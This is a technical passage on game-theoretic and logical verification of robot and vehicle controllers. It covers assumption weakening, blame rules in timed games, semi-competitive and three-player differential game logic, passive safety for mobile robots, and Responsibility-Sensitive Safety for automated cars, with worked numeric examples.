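An engineer can also start with a convenient assumption and let an algorithm weaken it. In Brenguier's example, a sender uses an unreliable network, and the initial assumption is that the network never loses two packets in a row. A controller built on this assumption might fail the first time two packets in a row are lost. The weakened assumption is only that the network does not lose every packet from some point on, and its controller keeps resending. Similarly, a robot at a crossing should keep waiting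 when someone steps out a third time, even if its proof assumes that pedestrians step out at most twice.

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for a permissive assumption rather than a smallest one. A permissive assumption does not exclude any play in which Angel achieves her goal. This matters when several teams design parts of a system separately, because too narrow an assumption might exclude the only solution that suits everybody. They build assumptions from three kinds of condition: Demon never makes a certain move, makes it only finitely often, or makes at least one move from a certain group infinitely often if the chance keeps arising.

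Groups improve on single live moves. Suppose the pedestrian can let the robot pass from the left kerb or the right kerb, and he visits both again and again. With single live moves, he has to give way infinitely often at each kerb, although the robot needs only one. A group condition lets him always step out from the left kerb as long as he keeps giving way at the right.

Giving up minimality also makes the computation easier. For parity goals, the algorithm of Anand and colleagues takes time proportional to at most n⁴. They compared their tool on 230 games with a reimplementation of GIST, an earlier tool based on forbidden and live moves. Their tool was faster on every game, averaging 65 seconds against 1,079 for GIST. GIST timed out after an hour on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption for another 20.

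### Stopping time

The finite games above proceed in turns, so there is always a next move. In continuous time, a player can also obstruct by making infinitely many moves in a finite time. If the pedestrian steps out after half a second, again a quarter of a second later, again an eighth of a second after that, and so on, he makes all his moves within one second and the robot never gets a turn.

de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003), in *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games*, give a rule for deciding who is to blame. In every round, both players secretly choose an action and a delay. The action with the shorter delay takes place, and if the delays are equal, it may be either. A player is blameless if their own action takes place only finitely often. Player i wins with goal Φ if the play belongs to

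`(td ∩ Φ) ∪ (Blameless_i \ td)`

where td is the set of plays in which time goes on without limit. If time goes on, the player has to achieve the goal. If it does not, the player has to be blameless.

Earlier rules combined the same ingredients differently, and de Alfaro and colleagues explain what goes wrong with each:

| Rule for winning | Problem |
|---|---|
| `Φ ∩ td` | Angel cannot win if Demon is able to stop time |
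| `Φ ∩ (td ∪ Blameless)` | Demon can stop time before Angel reaches her destination |
| `(Φ ∩ td) ∪ Blameless` | both players can win the same game, with opposite goals |

Under the new rule, at most one player can win, and sometimes neither can, such as when both keep choosing a delay of zero. Unlike the hybrid games of dGL, these timed games are therefore not determined, so Demon may have no winning strategy even when Angel has none.

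Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the rule blames the wrong player. Suppose a traffic light controlled by Demon has to change within one second, and until then the robot can only wait. Each round, Angel has to propose a waiting time that ends before the second is up, and Demon always proposes a longer one. Her shorter wait takes effect every time, and the waits add up to less than a second, so she is blamed for stopping time and Demon wins without ever changing the light. Geeraerts and colleagues fixed this by letting a player with no available action sit out the round, so Demon has to change the light or take the blame himself. With a further change to the rule, they built the first working solver for timed games with parity goals.

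The blame rule still allows the pedestrian to keep obstructing the robot. In an example that Geeraerts and colleagues use, adapted here to the crossing, the robot may set off once the pedestrian has been back at the kerb for any length of time, however short. If Angel always plans to set off after half a second, the pedestrian can step out after a quarter of a second each time, and she waits for ever while time goes on. She can win by halving her delay every round, because he can then stop her only by making all his moves within a second. But no real robot can react faster and faster without limit. If it needs 0.2 seconds to set off, a pedestrian who steps out every 0.1 seconds can block it for ever without stopping time.

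### Bounded waiting

A hybrid proof usually needs a deadline for the obstruction to end, as well as a minimum length for each round. Assuming only that the opponent "eventually" stops gives no time bound for sizing a battery or avoiding a tram. An opponent test cannot express that assumption either, because Demon passes or fails a test at a particular moment and no finite play violates a fairness assumption.

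In the following game, the robot must travel 5 metres from the line to get across. Here x is the robot's position, s is 1 while the pedestrian blocks the way and 0 otherwise, and c is the total time he has blocked it. For simplicity, the robot either stands still or moves at 1 m/s.

```
1   (s := 0 ∩ s := 1);  !(s = 0 ∨ (c < T ∧ x = 0));
2   v := *;  ?(v = 0 ∨ v = 1);
3   t := 0;  {x' = v, c' = s, t' = 1  &  t ≤ ε}^d;  !(t = ε)
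```

In line 1, Demon may block the way only if he has not used up his T seconds and the robot has not yet set off. The final test makes every round last exactly ε seconds. Without it, Demon could play zero-length rounds for ever. He can always pass this test, because nothing else in line 3 ends the motion early.

The progress claim is that Angel can reach x ≥ 5 if she decides how often to repeat the three lines. Her strategy is to wait when s is 1 and drive when s is 0. With T = 20 and ε = 0.5, consider the quantity

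`(T − c) + (5 − x)`

The quantity starts at 25. In a blocked round c grows by 0.5, and in any other round x grows by 0.5, so the quantity falls by 0.5 every round. The robot has therefore crossed after at most 50 rounds, or 25 seconds. A fairness assumption alone gives no such bound, because it doesn't limit how often the pedestrian may step out first.

The clock c has to measure the total time that the pedestrian obstructs the robot. If each obstruction could last at most 20 seconds but the pedestrian could step out again at once, the robot would still wait for ever.

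One can estimate T from recorded waiting times, as with braking limits, but a mistake is less dangerous here. Angel drives only when the way is free, so her safety does not depend on T. If a pedestrian blocks the crossing for longer than T, the robot arrives late. It is therefore best to prove safety separately, without the deadline, unless the robot is waiting somewhere dangerous, such as on a tram track.

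## Assuming that the opponent also wants to avoid the collision

If Angel and Demon are pilots on a collision course, a crash counts as a win for Demon in dGL, even though he dies in it. An ordinary safety proof therefore guards against a suicidal pilot, but the real pilot wants to survive as much as Angel does. The earlier repairs took moves away from Demon or limited how long he could obstruct Angel. Another option is to let Demon keep his moves but give him his own goal, such as avoiding the collision.

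In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) proposed this kind of assumption for the automatic construction of systems. They argued that the other agents a system meets usually have objectives other than making it fail.

Assuming that the opponent also wants to avoid the collision is risky. In a grid game from *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012), two players have to pass each other to reach their goals. A player who assumes that the other will help sometimes collides, while one who assumes the worst never moves, because a hostile opponent could always block the way and each step carries a penalty.

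### Players with separate goals

Butte and Platzer's semi-competitive logic extends dGL to two players with separate goals. The formula `⟨α⟩(P, Q)` means that Angel has a winning strategy for her goal P in the game α when Demon's goal is Q. The formula `[α](P, Q)` means that Demon has a winning strategy for Q. The players can both win or both lose.

A player who can still win chooses only moves that lead to that win and, among those, picks one that lets the other player win too, if possible. A player who can no longer win does not try to help the other win.

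Butte and Platzer illustrate these rules with two aircraft that are still on the ground. Angel's aircraft is short of 3 litres of orange juice and Demon's of 5 litres of tomato juice. Each has plenty of what the other needs, and too much juice is as bad as too little:

`o = 0 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨{t' = 1}; {o' = 1}^d⟩ (o = 3, t = 5)`

Angel first pours tomato juice into Demon's tank, stopping when she chooses. Demon then pours orange juice into hers. In ordinary dGL, Angel would lose because Demon could refuse to pour anything. Here she wins by pouring exactly 5 litres. This meets Demon's goal whatever he does next, so he has to pour the amount she needs. If she had poured only 4 litres, he would already have lost and could leave her passengers thirsty.

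Demon gains nothing by pouring the orange juice, so Angel wins only because of the rule that players break ties in each other's favour. Butte and Platzer also need this rule because, if players chose at random between equally good moves, giving both of them easier goals could reduce the number of states from which they win.

### Splitting the game in two

The central result, Lemma 4 of the paper, reduces the new formula to two ordinary ones:

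`⟨α⟩(P, Q)  ↔  ⟨α⟩P  ∨  ⟨α^(−d)⟩(P ∧ Q)`

The game `α^(−d)` is α with every dual operator removed, so Angel makes both players' moves. Her winning region therefore consists of the states from which she can beat an adversary and the states from which joint play reaches both goals. In the juice game, Angel can't beat an adversary, but joint play reaches both goals, since a single person with both jugs could pour 5 litres and then 3.

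The split works because the players can decide at the start whether to cooperate. If they will have to compete later, they cannot both win, so neither has a reason to help earlier. If they can both win, they can work towards that from the first move.

When the goals are complementary, Q is ¬P, so no state satisfies both. The second half is then false, which leaves the ordinary formula `⟨α⟩P`. Existing theorems about hostile opponents therefore keep their meaning.

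For other goals, determinacy fails, so Demon does not always have a winning strategy that certifies Angel's loss. One has to prove two things instead:

`[α]¬P  ∧  [α^(−d)]¬(P ∧ Q)`

The first part says that an adversary could stop her, and the second that no joint play reaches both goals.

Both halves are ordinary dGL formulas, so one can try to prove them with existing tools. Butte and Platzer point out that this doubles the work and gets awkward when each half holds in only some of the starting states. Their own proof rules postpone the split, which comes only in the second-to-last step of the juice proof.

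### Two cars in a narrow passage

Two cars approach each other in a passage one lane wide. They are 40 metres apart, and neither reverses. Each travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². A car needs 15²/(2·6) = 18.75 metres to stop, so the two together need 37.5 metres. Every second a driver waits before braking adds 15 metres to that total.

| Angel brakes after | Demon brakes after | Gap needed |
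|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s | 37.5 m |
| 0 s | 1 s | 52.5 m |
| 1 s | 1 s | 67.5 m |
| 0 s | never | no gap is enough |

Let p be Angel's delay and q Demon's. The game then has the same form as the one with the juice:

`p = 0 ∧ q = 0 → ⟨{p' = 1}; {q' = 1}^d⟩ (S, S)`

where S stands for `37.5 + 15·p + 15·q < 40`. Each player lets their own delay grow from zero for as long as they like, and both have the goal S, that the cars stop before they touch.

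Angel wins if Demon also wants to avoid the collision, because the cars stop 2.5 metres apart when both brake immediately. She loses to an adversarial Demon, who can wait a second before braking. Both players would lose if they started from 37 metres.

This model uses delays instead of the cars' motion in order to avoid a trap. A hostile Demon uses his control of time to stop the play at the moment of a crash, but one who shares the goal can use it to end the play before anything happens. With Angel's car at x and Demon's at y, the formula

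`⟨{x' = 15, y' = −15}^d⟩ (x < y, x < y)`

is true even if the cars are 1 metre apart and nobody can brake, because Demon may stop the motion after zero seconds. A model with a shared safety goal has to keep the play going until the danger is over, for example by including in the goal that both cars have stopped. For aircraft, which can come too close and then fly on, it also has to record the smallest distance so far.

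### When each driver waits for the other

Suppose each driver knows the other wants to live, and each waits a second for the other to brake. They are then 10 metres apart, and even if both brake as hard as they can, they collide at a closing speed of about 26 m/s. Butte and Platzer note that knowing each other's goals can help both players, but warn that it doesn't help if each relies on the other to prevent the crash.

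In their logic, waiting for the other player is not a winning strategy here. Working backwards shows that Demon can still prevent the crash after Angel's choice only if 15·p < 2.5, which means that she has waited less than a sixth of a second. In that case he will brake in time; otherwise, both lose. Angel can count on Demon's help when he moves, but she must choose a short enough delay herself.

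A corollary of Lemma 4 shows that, in all games, both players can win from exactly those states where joint play reaches both goals. Mutual trust alone therefore never makes a state winning.

However, the cars avoid the crash in this logic because it assumes that nobody makes this mistake. The theorem covers only a Demon who cooperates, and here the two delays must total less than a sixth of a second. If each driver needs half a second to respond, the cars need 52.5 metres to stop, so they crash even if both drivers want to avoid it. A realistic model would include those response times as lower limits on p and q, which would make the joint half of the formula false at 40 metres.

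### Choosing the opponent's goal

Demon's goal Q is an assumption of the proof, just like an opponent test. In Lemma 4, Q appears only in `P ∧ Q`, so an easier goal for Demon can only enlarge Angel's winning region. If Q is "true", Demon wins whatever happens and always has to help Angel, so even a driver who is looking at his phone and has no goal would count as fully cooperative.

If the other driver wants to live, rather than to cause a collision at any cost, the system's task can be posed as one of two rational synthesis problems. Both concern Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) defines the cooperative problem as finding one equilibrium in which the system does well enough, and the non-cooperative problem as finding a strategy for the system that does well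 enough in every equilibrium the other players might settle into in response.

Suppose Angel brakes at once. If Demon wants to live, he is in equilibrium only if he brakes in time, so she is safe in both senses. If he is indifferent, any delay is an equilibrium for him, even one that kills them both, so she is safe only in the cooperative sense. The semi-competitive formula is true in either case, so one should check that Demon's stated goal requires him to avoid the crash.

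A goal can also be too demanding. Suppose Demon wants to survive and to drive on for at least a second before braking. At 40 metres he cannot do both. He has already lost, so he has no reason to help Angel, and she loses too. A real driver in a hurry would still brake to survive, but in this logic a goal is either met or missed, and a player cannot prefer one failure to another. It is therefore better to leave out the extra second of driving and state only the goal that Demon would not give up, which is survival.

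Even a reasonable assumption about the other driver's goal may be wrong. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, simulated a car that meets another on a two-lane road. When its planner assumed full cooperation, the car barely changed course, because the planner expected the other car to swerve. They therefore had the planner assume that other drivers first try to cause a collision, as if dangerously distracted, and then cooperate. When the first phase lasted 5 seconds, the car moved outwards to avoid the other. Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest first phase that changes the normal plan only slightly. Their planner solved each oncoming-car problem in under half a second, but it computes approximate equilibria and does not prove safety.

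Ordinary dGL can express a similar compromise. With the opponent test `!(q ≤ 1)`, Demon may wait for up to a second but must then brake. Angel wins from any gap above 52.5 metres by braking at once. This is 15 metres more than the shared goal requires, but the proof no longer depends on what Demon wants or knows about Angel. The longer gap seems well worth it for a car that meets human drivers.

### Choosing at the same time

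Both logics let the players move in turn, and each player sees the other's earlier moves. This makes little difference in the passage, because braking at once is safest whatever the other driver does. It matters much more when one player's right choice depends on what the other does.

Suppose the road is wide enough for the cars to pass if both drivers swerve to their own right or both to their own left. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) models this encounter as a game with three equilibria: everyone goes right, everyone goes left, or everyone picks a side at random with equal probability. In the third equilibrium, half of all pairs choose incompatible sides.

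The semi-competitive formula is true here because one driver can see which side the other has chosen and match it. In ordinary dGL, making Angel choose first would expose the problem, but it does not here because a single player makes both choices in the joint half of Lemma 4 and therefore knows both. The same gap would affect a proof about two pilots who could avoid each other if one climbed and the other descended, since they could both climb even though both want to survive.

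In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study how two machines can agree without communicating. They cite reports of automated cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. In their basic example, two robots choose between two charging bays, each with room for one. A robot that sees the other's choice can take the free bay. If both choose at the same moment, they may pick the same bay, and they always will if their programs and views are identical.

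Their solution gives each robot a number, its "opinion", which changes continuously in response to the other's:

`z₁' = −3·z₁ + 3·tanh(3·(z₁ − z₂))`

The second robot uses the same equation with the numbers exchanged. A positive opinion means a preference for the left bay, and a negative one means a preference for the right. If both opinions are exactly zero, they stay at zero, but any small difference between them grows until one is close to 1 and the other is close to −1. Without a radio link, each robot estimates the other's opinion from how the other robot moves.

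Qi and colleagues tested the method on a car that merges from a slip road. It merged safely in all 100 runs against cars that held a random speed, and in all 100 against cars that used the same method with random preferences. The guarantee holds only if the other car is willing to carry out one of the acceptable plans, and the opinions need time to settle before any car acts.

Two drivers 40 metres apart, with a sixth of a second to spare, do not have time to negotiate. They should brake first and then negotiate who backs out of the passage. The inference method in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters and Tomlin, 2020) may also help with this second stage. In simulation, a robot inferred which equilibrium the people around it were aiming for and adopted it, which lowered the costs for everyone.

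### Three players and their coalitions

With three players, it matters who cooperates with whom. The three-player logic that Butte presented in July 2026 labels every choice, test and motion with the number of the player responsible for it. A coalition is any group of one or more players, so there are seven possible coalitions. A coalition wins if it reaches the goals of all its members, whatever the other players do. For a list C of coalitions, ◇C means that at least one of them can win, and □C means that all of them can.

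Butte's example is set at a remote filling station with 5 litres of petrol left. Player 1 drives a car, player 2 is the attendant, and player 3 rides a motorcycle. Both travellers need all 5 litres to reach the next town, and the attendant does not care who gets them. The game is

`{c' = 1}₂ ∪₂ {m' = 1}₂`

where c and m are the litres in the car and the motorcycle. The attendant chooses which tank to fill and when to stop. For the coalitions that include the car driver, the results are:

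| Coalition | Can it win? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| driver alone | no | the attendant may serve the motorcyclist |
| driver and attendant | yes | the attendant fills the car |
| driver and motorcyclist | no | they cannot both have the petrol |
| all three | no | the same |

The ◇ formula for the driver is therefore true and the □ formula is false. The motorcyclist also has a winning coalition with the attendant, although only one of the travellers can leave. A true ◇ formula means that a winning coalition can form, but it may not.

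A safety proof is more informative if it names the coalition. Suppose a third car follows Angel into the narrow passage. She and the oncoming driver can stop 2.5 metres apart, but a hostile driver behind her could push her into the other car. The coalition of Angel and the oncoming driver therefore loses, but a coalition of all three wins if the third driver has enough room to stop. An engineer can identify whose cooperation the proof relies on by finding the smallest winning coalition.

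The logic reduces to ordinary dGL. For a given coalition, Angel makes all its members' moves and Demon makes everyone else's. A ◇ formula becomes a series of these two-player formulas joined by "or", and a □ formula becomes a series joined by "and". Butte proves that every three-player formula has an equivalent in dGL, so the third player makes models easier to write but doesn't make the logic more expressive. If player 3 has no moves, the two halves of Lemma 4 correspond to the coalition of player 1 alone and the coalition of players 1 and 2.

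Neither paper applies its logic to a real collision-avoidance system. Butte and Platzer begin with two aircraft on a collision course, but leave verifying such a system to a full case study. For future work, Butte lists an implementation in a theorem prover, case studies and an extension to more than three players. The ACAS X games still treat the intruder as an adversary with limited acceleration.

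Butte and Platzer propose the extension that matters most for the narrow passage, which is to cover players who do not always cooperate when they should. Such players would have to actively agree to cooperate before either could rely on the other.

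## Proving that the controller is not to blame

The repairs so far limit what Demon can do or make assumptions about what he wants. Another option is to leave Demon unchanged and change Angel's goal. The driver of the boxed-in car cannot stop others from hitting her, but she can make sure that any collision is somebody else's fault.

To write this as a game, one adds three variables that start at 0 and record what has happened. The variable c becomes 1 if there is a collision, f becomes 1 if someone other than Angel breaks a duty, and g becomes 1 if Angel breaks one of hers. Her goal changes from c = 0 to

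`(c = 0 ∨ f = 1) ∧ g = 0`

An opponent test also lets Angel win when Demon breaks a rule, but it ends the game at that moment. With this goal, the game continues, so Angel can still have duties after Demon's violation, such as braking for a car that has cut in front of her.

The hard part is choosing the duties. Angel can cause harm and remain blameless if hers are too weak, but she loses the game again if they are too strong.

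### Four notions of safety for a robot

Mitsch and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for a wheeled robot (Angel) among obstacles (Demon). They used differential dynamic logic, which is related to dGL but has no players. In this logic, [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. Their robot may make any move that passes certain tests, so a theorem about every run covers all controllers whose moves pass those tests.

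The robot drives forwards at speed v along straight lines or curves. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Its distance from an obstacle is d, and the obstacle's speed is v_o. The four notions of safety are:

```
static:               d > 0
passive:              v ≠ 0 → d > 0
passive friendly:     the passive property, and
                      (v = 0 ∧ d > R ∧ 0 ≤ v_o ≤ V) → ⟨obstacle⟩(d > 0 ∧ v_o = 0)
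passive orientation:  v ≠ 0 → (d > 0 ∨ (unseen ∧ |β| < γ))
```

Static safety means the robot never touches anything. Passive safety allows contact only while the robot is standing still. The friendly version adds that, once the robot has stopped, an obstacle more than R away can also stop. In the orientation version, the robot is also blameless if it hits something that was outside its field of view when it chose its current curve, as long as it has stayed within the area it could see then. Here γ is the width of the field of view, and β is the angle the robot has turned since choosing the curve.

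The robot may always brake. Before it accelerates or chooses a new curve, it must check its distance from the obstacles. Three quantities go into that check:

```
S = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)     the robot's stopping distance
t = v/b + (A/b + 1)·ε                      the robot's stopping time
R = τ·V + V²/(2·b_o)                       the obstacle's stopping distance
```

S and t allow for one more round of full acceleration before the robot begins to brake.

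| Notion | Condition | What must be known about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| static | d > S | they never move |
| passive | d > S + V·t | top speed V |
| passive friendly | d > S + V·t + R | V, weakest braking b_o, longest reaction time τ |
| passive orientation | the passive condition for visible obstacles, and γ·r > S for a curve of radius r | V |

In one example, a robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. The obstacles move at up to 1 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² or more, and react within half a second. Mitsch and colleagues use distances of 1.25 and 0.25 metres to represent a corridor and a doorway.

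| | Static | Passive | Passive friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed at 1 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.70 m | 2.70 m |
| Top speed 1.25 m from an obstacle | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Top speed 0.25 m from an obstacle | 0.61 m/s | 0.13 m/s | may not set off |

The last two columns treat the door frame as if it could move toward the robot at 1 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues remove this excess caution with a model that gives each obstacle its own top speed. Walls have a top speed of zero, so the robot can pass through an empty doorway at 0.61 m/s.

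Under passive orientation safety, a robot with a 120-degree field of view moving at 1 m/s may choose only curves with a radius of at least 0.29 metres, because on a tighter curve it could not stop within the area it has seen. But it can ignore what is behind it. Under plain passive safety, an obstacle close behind can force the robot to stop even when a new curve would lead away from the obstacle.

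Further theorems cover imperfect sensors and brakes. An error of up to 10 centimetres in the robot's measured position adds 10 centimetres to the distance. If the brakes might deliver only half the intended force, the passive distance at 1 m/s grows from 1.70 to 3.30 metres. Another theorem lets obstacles change speed and direction any number of times between two of the robot's decisions, as the intruder can in the ACAS X games.

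### Stopping in someone else's way

If everyone follows the passive safety rule, nobody collides, because at least one party to a collision must be moving. But if only the robot follows it, the robot can still do harm. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it may stop where an obstacle can no longer avoid it.

Suppose the robot and a cart are heading towards each other, each at 1 m/s, and the robot starts to brake when they are 1.6 metres apart. It stops one second later, after 0.5 metres. By then the cart has moved 1 metre, which leaves a gap of 10 centimetres, but the cart's driver needs half a second to react and another half metre to brake. The cart hits the robot, but the robot has kept its passive guarantee because it was standing still.

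A friendly robot would have had to brake about a metre earlier. Braking at 2.6 metres leaves a gap of 1.1 metres, and the cart needs only 1 metre to stop. If the driver keeps driving anyway, the collision is the driver's fault.

Leaving the other vehicle room to stop requires more knowledge and more space. If a forklift truck travels at 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², and its driver needs a second to react, its stopping distance R alone is 6 metres.

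The implication in the friendly property is true even when the robot has stopped too close, because d > R is then false. The distance condition protects the cart by ensuring that d > R when the robot comes to rest. An obstacle that can stop instantly can always avoid a collision, so Mitsch and colleagues have it control its acceleration instead of its speed. As printed, however, their model limits that acceleration only from above. Without the extra condition that the acceleration is at least −b_o, the obstacle can still brake arbitrarily hard.

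### Showing that a blameless robot gets somewhere

A robot that never moves is never to blame under the passive rule. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their robot can make progress, in four settings:

| Task | Main conditions | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|
| reach a waypoint on a straight line | no obstacles; a large enough goal region | at least one run reaches the region, and none overshoots it |
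| reach it before a deadline | also a long enough deadline | every run stops in the region in time |
| cross an intersection | the obstacle never moves slower than V_min | at least one run gets across |
| cross it before a deadline | also a long enough deadline | every run gets across in time |

To reach a waypoint, the robot slows to an approach speed V_g near the goal. The goal region must be longer than V_g·ε + V_g²/(2b), or the robot could drive through it before stopping. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot in the example needs a region of at least 15 centimetres. If the region begins 10 metres away and the robot starts from rest, the deadline must allow half a second to speed up, 20 seconds to drive, half a second to stop and 0.05 seconds to react, or about 21 seconds.

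At an intersection, an obstacle could park in the middle. Mitsch and colleagues rule this out with the minimum speed V_min, which serves the same purpose as the limit on total blocking time in the crossing game. The robot passes in front of the obstacle if it can do so safely even when the obstacle accelerates. Otherwise, it may pass behind the obstacle, or fall back on collision avoidance and wait.

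The theorem without a deadline is weaker than it looks. It proves only that at least one run gets across, and a run includes the obstacle's moves as well as the robot's, so the robot may need the obstacle to cooperate.

The version with a deadline covers every run, and so every permitted obstacle. Suppose the robot is waiting 2 metres from the intersection, and the obstacle is 6 metres from the intersection and never moves slower than 0.5 m/s. The obstacle needs at most 12 seconds to get there. The robot then needs up to 0.05 seconds to detect that the way is free and 2 seconds at full acceleration to reach the intersection. Any deadline above 14.05 seconds is therefore long enough.

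### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Standing still is a poor test of innocence on a motorway, where stopping in a lane can itself cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start instead from the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of that duty. It formalises five common-sense rules:

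1. Keep far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move in front of them.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless that would cause a different one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the interpretation of the duty of care to be useful as well as safe. If the duty forbade every lane change that disturbed anyone else, a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

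The definitions apply to two cars at a time. Their lengthwise distance is safe if it satisfies the formula for one car following another. Their sideways distance is safe if they would stay apart even if both accelerated towards each other for the response time and then braked sideways. A situation is dangerous when neither distance is safe. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, but this is not dangerous while they are far enough apart sideways.

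The blame time of a dangerous situation is the last safe moment before it began. (Later versions of the paper call the start of the danger the "danger threshold time".) What the drivers must do next, their proper response, depends on which distance was still safe at the blame time:

- If it was the lengthwise distance, as when one car catches up with another, the rear car may accelerate within its limit during the response time and must then brake at a minimum rate. The front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.
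- If it was the sideways distance, as when one car drifts towards another, both may accelerate sideways within a limit during the response time. After that, each must stop moving towards the other.

A car is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly at any time between the blame time and the impact. Both cars can be responsible.

Where two routes cross, one usually has priority. If a car on the other route can still stop before the crossing, the situation is safe. If the situation becomes dangerous, that car must brake, while the car with priority may drive on normally. But priority does not entitle a driver to hit a car that is already in the crossing. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a car that had a red light is stuck in the middle of a junction. A driver with a green light must brake for it if there is enough room, so having a green light does not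 by itself clear a driver of blame.

The definitions also require a driver who has done nothing wrong to make a minimal evasive effort. If another car cuts in too close, the driver behind must brake at a set rate once the response time has passed.

### An unsafe cut-in, step by step

Angel is driving at 30 m/s. Demon is in the next lane at 25 m/s, 20 metres ahead of her and 2 metres to the side, and he starts drifting towards her lane at 1 m/s. With a response time of half a second and the limits from the earlier table (2 m/s² for her acceleration, 6 for her braking and 8 for his), the safe lengthwise distance is 56 metres. If the sideways limits are 1 m/s² for accelerating and 2 m/s² for braking, with a margin of 10 centimetres, the safe sideways distance is about 1.5 metres.

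| Time | Sideways gap | Lengthwise gap | What happens under RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 20 m | no danger, because the sideways distance is safe |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 17.5 m | the blame time; the danger begins |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 15 m | Demon must start to brake sideways; Angel must not move towards him |
| 2.0 s | none | 10 m | Demon, who has not braked, enters Angel's path |
| 2.5 s | none | 7.5 m | Angel must brake |

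If Demon had responded properly after one second, he would have stopped drifting within 25 centimetres, with 75 centimetres to spare. He kept going, so he is responsible for any collision that follows.

Suppose the required evasive braking is 4 m/s². From 2.5 seconds on, Angel needs 1.25 seconds to slow to Demon's speed, and the gap shrinks by another 3.1 metres. She avoids the collision with more than 4 metres left.

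If Demon had started only 14 metres ahead, the gap would have been 1.5 metres when Angel began to brake, and she would have hit him from behind about a third of a second later. He alone would still be responsible, because the danger began with his drift and she did everything required of her. In the original case, if Angel ignores her evasive duty and never brakes, she hits Demon after 4 seconds and they share the responsibility.

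Demon is at fault only while the danger lasts. If the cars get back to a safe distance and a new danger arises later, the new danger has its own blame time, and the old cut-in no longer counts.

### If everyone complies, and if only one car does

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if all of them respond properly. For any two cars, the argument is an induction over time:

1. Start at a moment when the situation is safe.
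2. If it never becomes dangerous, the cars never collide, because every collision happens in a dangerous situation.
3. If it does become dangerous, both cars respond properly. The safe distances are large enough for these responses to keep the cars apart until the danger has passed or they are no longer approaching each other.
4. When the situation is safe again, return to step 1. If it never is, the cars still do not collide.

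This extends from two cars to many only if a driver can respond properly to all the others at once. The proper responses do not conflict, because they limit acceleration or require braking along the driver's own route, and she can obey the strictest limit. They would conflict if RSS also required a front car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, because a driver with another car braking ahead of her would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

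The guarantee is much weaker for a car that complies alone. If it collides with a car it could see, the other car must have failed to respond properly, because the argument above rules out such a collision when both cars do. The guarantee doesn't limit how often these collisions happen or how severe they are, so the boxed-in car can respond properly and still be crushed.

Hidden objects make it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose Angel follows a car at a safe distance and that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary one. Angel has no room to swerve and hits the stationary car. Under RSS, she could assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it, so she is not responsible. The stationary car is not responsible either. The driver who swerved broke a duty but was not in the collision. The variable f in Angel's goal must therefore cover everyone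 on the road, including those who do not collide.

Without that assumption, Angel would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden directly in front of the one she is following. At 30 m/s, even with brakes that achieve 10 m/s², she would need a gap of at least 45 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider more than drivers normally keep. They also prove that there are still no collisions if everyone complies with the rules, including those for hidden objects.

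### Logical and machine-checked versions

The original proofs are ordinary mathematics, and the five rules are informal. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, separates what one has to prove from what one assumes. An RSS rule consists of a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, and a proper response. It has to meet two requirements:

- if the condition is true and the car carries out the response, there is no collision, provided that others act responsibly;
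- the response itself respects the five common-sense rules, so that others can rely on this car in turn.

The two requirements correspond to the two halves of Angel's goal. For one car following another, Hasuo proves the first requirement as a theorem but can argue only informally for the second, because nobody has defined the five rules precisely. A claim that a car is blameless can therefore be less rigorous than the collision proof it depends on.

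*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives machine-checked proofs in KeYmaera X that cars following its version of the lengthwise rules do not collide, and that the rules are optimal in the lengthwise direction. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves safety, so the proofs carry over to the code. If a model has not been proved safe, a crash while testing its code reveals a fault in the model.

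Each traffic situation needs its own rule, and using the wrong one can be dangerous. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu et al., 2023) cites a report that the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection although an RSS software library was supervising it. The paper attributes this to the library essentially applying the rule for one-way traffic.

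Their own method derives a rule for a car that turns across the path of an oncoming one. An engineer describes each car in a separate diagram that shows its driving modes and the events that make it switch between them. Software combines the diagrams and works out a condition under which the chosen response is safe. In experiments, the condition was safe and not overly cautious.

Haydon and colleagues prove that there is no collision if all vehicles follow the rules. They explicitly treat compliance as a separate assumption, which has to rest on safety systems in the cars, on law and on social pressure. They consider it realistic because the rules are mild, for example that pedestrians do not jump onto motorways. Mild rules are easier to follow, but people do sometimes run onto motorways.

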